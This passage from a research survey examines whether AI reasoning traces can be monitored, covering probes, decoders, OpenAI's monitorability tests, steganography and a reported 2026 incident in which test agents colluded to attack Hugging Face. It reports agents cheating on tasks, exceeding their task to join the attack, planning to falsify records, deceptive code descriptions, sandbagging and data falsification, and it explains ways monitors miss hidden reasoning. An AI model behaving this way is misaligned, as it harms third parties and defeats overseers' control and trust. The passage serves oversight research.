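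The study's definition of reliance may also raise the probes' scores. The suggested answer was always correct, so in every case of reliance the model would have been wrong without the hint. If a model follows nearly every hint, a probe can score well by detecting which questions are too hard for the model, without detecting the hint's influence. This would not work in the same way with misleading hints. The results also come from a single model with about one billion parameters, which researchers had deliberately trained to rely on hints.

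### What a monitor registers but does not report

A probe can also read the monitor's activations, which might encode evidence of a hack that the monitor leaves out of its report. The failure would then be in the monitor, since the reasoning trace would contain the evidence.

Decoding the monitor's activations avoids the main ambiguity of decoding the agent's. The activations of a monitor that did not write the record depend only on what it has read and on its general knowledge. If they distinguish hacks from honest work better than the task alone would allow, the record must contain the evidence.

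Researchers have tried to put a monitor's activations into words with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two models trained together. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, though in practice they are often informative.

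The method gave mixed results on monitors that were judging coding agents. At ordinary points in the record, its descriptions mostly identified the kind of text, such as command-line output. They were more useful when the monitor was directly asked whether the agent had cheated and gave its answer. A word-counting classifier trained on those descriptions often outperformed the monitor's own yes-or-no verdict. When the monitor wrote out its reasoning before judging, a classifier trained on that reasoning caught more of the hacks the monitor had missed, though the descriptions caught a few that it did not. For a developer, asking the monitor to reason in writing is the easier first step.

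Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, caution that a probe outperforming a monitor's verdict does not by itself show that the monitor recognised the hack and failed to report it. The probe was trained on labelled examples that the monitor never received. The monitor's activations will represent a record's length and commands whether or not the monitor connects them with cheating, and the probe can learn that connection from the labels. Training an equally simple classifier on the record's words would show how much the labels contribute. If it catches as many hacks as the probe, there is no need to suppose that the monitor knew about them.

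### Labels, correlates and new behaviour

The same control applies to probes on the agent. Researchers usually compare a probe with a prompted monitor that has seen no labelled examples, so the probe's advantage may come from the labels rather than from access to the activations. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues trained a text decoder on the same labels as their probes. The decoder was a linear classifier on the word counts of each trace, with more weight on words that were rare in other traces. They compared it with three kinds of probe and with GPT-5.2 as a prompted monitor.

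Their seven main tasks included predicting whether a model would soon stop reasoning and detecting whether it had copied a hint or was only agreeing with the user. They scored each reader by multiplying the share of positive cases it correctly identified by the share of negative ones. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a reader that always gives the same verdict scores 0.

On data unlike the training examples, the word counter and the attention probes both scored clearly above chance. Every trained method did better on average than every version of the monitor, but the ranking is uncertain because there were only seven tasks, and the monitor did as well or better on several of them. Where a word counter does as well as a probe, the useful signal is in the text, and a reader of the text can learn it from examples.

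The task of predicting when Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning shows that a monitor can fail even when it has the evidence it needs. All the probes scored above 0.90 at ranking cases from unfamiliar data, where chance is 0.5. The versions of GPT-5.2 that gave only a verdict predicted a stop in at least 97% of cases, but Qwen was about to stop in only half of them. The test set had just 58 examples, and Ivanova and colleagues don't rule out that a better prompt or another monitor would solve the task.

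To make this task's labels reliable, the researchers had the model continue from each test excerpt 50 times and kept the excerpt only if at least 45 continuations agreed. They also removed superficial clues such as length, since longer excerpts are more likely to be near the end of a trace. They balanced positive and negative cases within each 500-token range and for each prompt.

A developer who studies cheating cannot always get such labels. *Reasoning Theater* used the model's own final answer as the label, and Ferreira and colleagues created theirs by running each question with and without a hint. Neither method would identify a hidden flaw in a program that passes all its tests. A trained text decoder has the same problem, but it can read traces from other models. Activations mean different things in different models, so a probe normally has to be retrained for each one.

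Evidence on how well probes work on new tasks is mixed. *Reasoning Theater* tested probes on GPQA-Diamond after training them only on MMLU-Redux. Averaged over the whole trace, they predicted 68% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 51% of GPT-OSS's, where guessing would give about 25%. Further training on 19 GPQA-Diamond questions made almost no difference. But both datasets use the same four answer letters, so this is a smaller change than moving from one kind of cheating to another. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, even a change of dataset made one probe nearly useless.

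A prompted monitor needs no labels and can respond to behaviour that nobody anticipated, so it is likely to fail in different cases from a probe. This is a reason to use both.

A developer with a working probe might want to include its output in the training reward. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way may become honest or may learn to evade the probe. The probes in *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* kept their recall when training rewarded models for satisfying a text monitor, but a reward for satisfying the probe would put pressure on the activations themselves.

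## What has been observed in frontier models

Most of the experiments described so far used open models, which researchers can retrain and whose activations they can read. Outsiders studying the most capable commercial models usually have only text to work with. The evidence about these models consists of odd passages that someone noticed, developers' tests of their own models, and an investigation of one large incident.

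### Strange words in real traces

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues published traces in which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, kept using words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" where they made little sense. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported GPT-5 passages in which "marinade" appeared for no obvious reason. Jose studied illegible traces the same year, using a language model to judge how readable they were.

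Odd wording doesn't show that the words mean anything to the model. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* reprints one of the o3 passages and says it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. A legibility rating can't settle this because it measures how readable the text is, not whether the model uses the odd wording. A test that replaces only the odd words with plain ones and keeps the text the same length would give better evidence.

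Strange text can have harmless causes. Reinforcement learning may reward a word just because it happened to appear in successful attempts. A limit on trace length encourages a model to drop grammar and invent abbreviations, and random noise in training can make its language drift. A phrase may also be jargon that a reader would understand with more context.

Ordinary text can also contain a code, as when an agent signals its plan by whether it opens with "To begin" or "First". Some methods of steganography produce text statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text. A developer who searches for strange words will therefore raise false alarms and miss well-hidden codes.

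### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a monitor can predict a particular property of a model's behaviour, whatever the model's trace looks like. The monitor's score should fall if strange wording hides information it needs. But the score would also fall if that information were missing from the trace, so a low score alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

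The OpenAI suite has three kinds of test. In one of them, the intervention test, the model does the same task with and without a change to the prompt, and the monitor has to determine whether the change influenced the answer. For example, the researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. In one trace the model wrote "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."

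In a process test, a problem has only a few known methods of reaching the correct answer, and the monitor has to find one of them in the trace. One physics problem asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts identified three methods of solving it, including one that uses the Lorentz factor from special relativity. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly used one of these methods, though it could in principle have found a new one.

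In an outcome-property test, the researchers can tell from the output what the model did. Some of the coding tasks are impossible, for example because they require an unachievable running time. If the model's code passes the task's tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect that.

The score, called g-mean², is the same product that Ivanova and colleagues used, the share of positive cases identified (TPR) times the share of negative cases cleared (TNR):

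$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

Unlike the F1 score, g-mean² does not depend on how often a model misbehaves. If a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cheating attempts and 99% of honest ones, its g-mean² is 0.98 however often the model cheats. Its F1 score is 0.99 if half the attempts are cheating, but 0.66 if 1% are.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint caused. If p₁ is the share of answers that match the hint when the model sees it, and p₀ is the share that match without it, then the hint must account for at least this fraction of the matching answers:

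$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

A monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it reports the hint's influence in at least a fraction R of the answers that match the hint. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses among four options without the hint, so p₀ is 25%. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so p₁ is 85% and R is 0.71. The hint caused 94% of the matching answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still get full marks. The measure becomes more exact as p₀ approaches zero, which is why Guan and colleagues recommend tasks where the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint.

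Process tests have no reliable negative cases, because a model can use the right theorem and still make an arithmetic mistake. Their score is the share of correct solutions in which the monitor finds a valid route.

### Which results concern missing information

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor for most of their results. The monitor did much better when given only the trace than when given only the model's actions and answers. Longer traces generally led to higher scores. A developer could also get a higher score at the same level of capability by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this takes more computing.

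These results mostly concern how much a model writes down. The clearest example of missing information comes from a set of tasks that are impossible because the tools fail or essential material is absent. Some models claimed to have finished these tasks, and their traces contained no sign of the lie. Such a lie probably takes no reasoning, so it need not appear in the trace.

A weak monitor scored higher when it had more computing time to examine a strong model's output, and its score rose faster with that time if it could read the reasoning trace. Since the extra time doesn't change the trace, the gain must come from information that the monitor had previously overlooked or failed to work out. The remaining errors could come from missing information or from a code that the monitor can't decipher even with more time.

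Asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the new trace also raised the scores in many of the tests. This gain shows that the model can supply useful information when asked, but not that the original trace contained it.

One acknowledged weakness is that every monitor was an OpenAI model, so the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models may be too high if monitor and model use language in similar ways. Among the models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest when monitored through its traces but relatively high when monitored through its actions. Repeating the test with a monitor from Anthropic, which makes Claude, would help to show whether Claude's traces contain less information or whether the OpenAI monitor is worse at reading them.

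### Models trained to obscure their traces

To check that the suite would detect a real decline in monitorability, Guan and colleagues trained two models about the size of o4-mini to write less revealing traces. They rewarded one for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability score fell sharply, mostly because it wrote far less. Trace length leveled off partway through training, but the score kept falling, and some traces shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel".

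Guan and colleagues think the filler words are unlikely to be steganography but can't rule it out. Training a decoder could help test whether the choice of filler word predicts what the model does next.

The other model lost reward for mentioning any of three topics, one of which was reward hacking. Its overall score didn't fall, and its score fell slightly on only one of 13 evaluations, the impossible coding tasks. The researchers suspect that the forbidden topics rarely came up in training. The result also shows that an average can easily hide a narrow omission, as Redwood Research feared with accidentally graded traces.

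Guan and colleagues also applied the suite to two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose early in both and then stayed roughly level, apart from a marked dip in the middle of the Codex run. The changes mostly tracked the length of the traces.

### GPT-6 Astra

Those fairly reassuring findings date from 2025. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its trace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains why, using an extended version of the same suite with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor.

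Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes shorter traces than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. Even a well-trained decoder could not recover a plan from an empty trace. In three of the tests, including the impossible coding tasks, the gap between the models largely closes when OpenAI compares longer traces of equal length.

In two other tests, the gap remains even for long traces. In one, the model gives a medical diagnosis with or without being told the patient's own opinion. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace seem independent of the opinion. However, Astra's final answers acknowledge the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's do. Someone who reads only the trace could therefore miss an influence that is disclosed in the answer.

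Some of the gap may come from information that the monitor overlooked. Astra's short traces from the impossible coding tasks often describe a workaround as ordinary modularisation (dividing code into parts), while GPT-5.6 Sol's more openly describe bypassing the constraint. OpenAI attributes the difference in scores mostly to the monitor's threshold for calling text suspicious, and partly to Astra's milder wording. It doesn't treat the wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

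Other apparent misses came from faults in the tests. In one test, the monitor had to judge whether Astra had permission for an action. Sometimes the permission came in a later message from the user, which the monitor couldn't see, and sometimes the monitor and the grader disagreed about which action needed permission.

OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning in Astra. In its main test, OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve a maths problem while working on software. These problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so it could not easily solve them without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions, and was told to look for irrelevant maths, detected the work every time.

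This is good evidence that Astra can't yet hide long calculations in text about something else. It is much weaker evidence that Astra can't hide short messages, such as the single bit that would record a decision to weaken a test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Astra solves maths problems without writing a reasoning trace. It found that Astra solves half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data. A model that can solve longer problems without a trace can more easily leave reasoning out of the traces it does write.

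Astra can also follow instructions about what to write while it thinks. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told the model to think about anything else. Astra's trace describes sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but the model answered correctly. The question required only recall, so the model did not need to write the answer in its trace in any form.

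AISI could generally understand Astra's raw traces, though they are more compressed than those of earlier models and contain more unclear phrases. AISI expects that some of these phrases would make sense with the right context. It also has preliminary evidence that the traces become harder to read late in a long task. AISI did not test whether the unclear phrases helped Astra solve problems.

OpenAI built Astra as a looped transformer, a design that passes activations through the same layers more than once. Fortune (2026) reports that the design alarmed several safety experts, mainly because other companies might take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, and not necessarily because Astra itself had become harder to monitor. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning traces, but is still investigating what did.

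Developers of other models have begun to run the public part of the suite. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studies a version of Google's Gemma that refines whole passages of text at a time instead of writing one token at a time. DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as ordinary Gemma, although its traces were shorter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size that shows its full traces. Beam did as well as GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tests and on a test with an encoded hint. Neither comparison can show whether the monitor failed because a trace lacked the information or because the trace concealed it.

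### Reading the traces of a real incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they learned from about 1,300 records with raw reasoning traces.

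The investigators found much of what they wanted to know written plainly in the agents' reasoning traces. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they wrote openly about looking for ways to cheat. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined the attack because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Some wanted to falsify the record of their actions, and in every case the investigators saw, the stated aim was to fool that scorer and not a person.

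The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read it. One wondered whether anyone logged its thoughts. Wijk and colleagues suggest, though they are not sure, that the models may have learned not to worry about their reasoning being read because OpenAI tries to avoid training on traces.

The researchers could not work out what other passages meant. OpenAI let them publish at most 30 raw excerpts, so they paraphrased others and marked the parts whose meaning they were unsure of. In one case, they could only guess that an agent was complaining that it lacked access to some management system.

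The agents' messages to each other had a similar problem. One agent asked for ideas about a task with "no consumer", meaning that no other part of the program used the output of the bug the agent was supposed to exploit. The message makes little sense by itself, but other agents often understood such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. Shared context can therefore produce a steganographic gap between an agent and an outside reader even if nobody intended to hide anything.

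The larger difficulty was the volume of the records, many of which were several million tokens long. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, using about $400,000 in computing credits. The model made mistakes that a careful person would probably have avoided. It overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of records. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively by giving a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description.

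The results also depended on how tampering was defined. With a strict definition, GPT-5.6 Sol found that at least 20% of the agents wanted to tamper with their records. Earlier, looser definitions, which included other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators could not rule out that their AI readers had lied to them, although they found no case of it.

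### Summaries, intentions and labels

Few outsiders get as much access as Wijk and colleagues did. Guan and colleagues left the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3 models out of their comparison because the companies provide only summaries of their reasoning. Summaries are a poor basis for comparing two readers because the model that writes them may remove a code, translate it or leave out the passage that mattered. A decoder's failure on a summary is therefore weak evidence about the original trace.

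Even summaries of reasoning traces may be unavailable. AISI found that up to 80% were missing in its long simulated cybersecurity tests of Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's traces for two of its three days of testing but had no access to those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The strongest check, an own-model reader, requires access to the model that wrote the trace as well as the raw trace. Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the incident, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it.

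Intentions are harder to establish than actions. If a model gives a wrong answer after being told that a good result would stop its deployment, it may have failed on purpose or not known the answer. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which in any single case and can only infer from the averages that some failures were deliberate. Many models also recognise that they are in a test. Apollo found statements to that effect in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. For that reason, Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence.

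Labels are scarce because the behaviour that matters most is rare. DiffusionGemma did not misbehave in the one public outcome-property test, so there was nothing for a monitor to detect. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks based on its employees' use of coding agents, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned. Those 34 would be a tiny training set for a decoder. The labels also come from a prompted monitor, so a decoder trained on them would learn to reproduce that monitor's outputs, including its errors.

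The monitorability section of the Astra system card compares monitors that see different material, such as traces, actions or both. It does not compare a prompted monitor with a decoder trained on labelled traces. That comparison would help distinguish information the prompted monitor overlooked from information missing from the traces. The impossible coding tasks would be practical for this comparison because OpenAI has the raw traces and can tell from the test results whether a model cheated.
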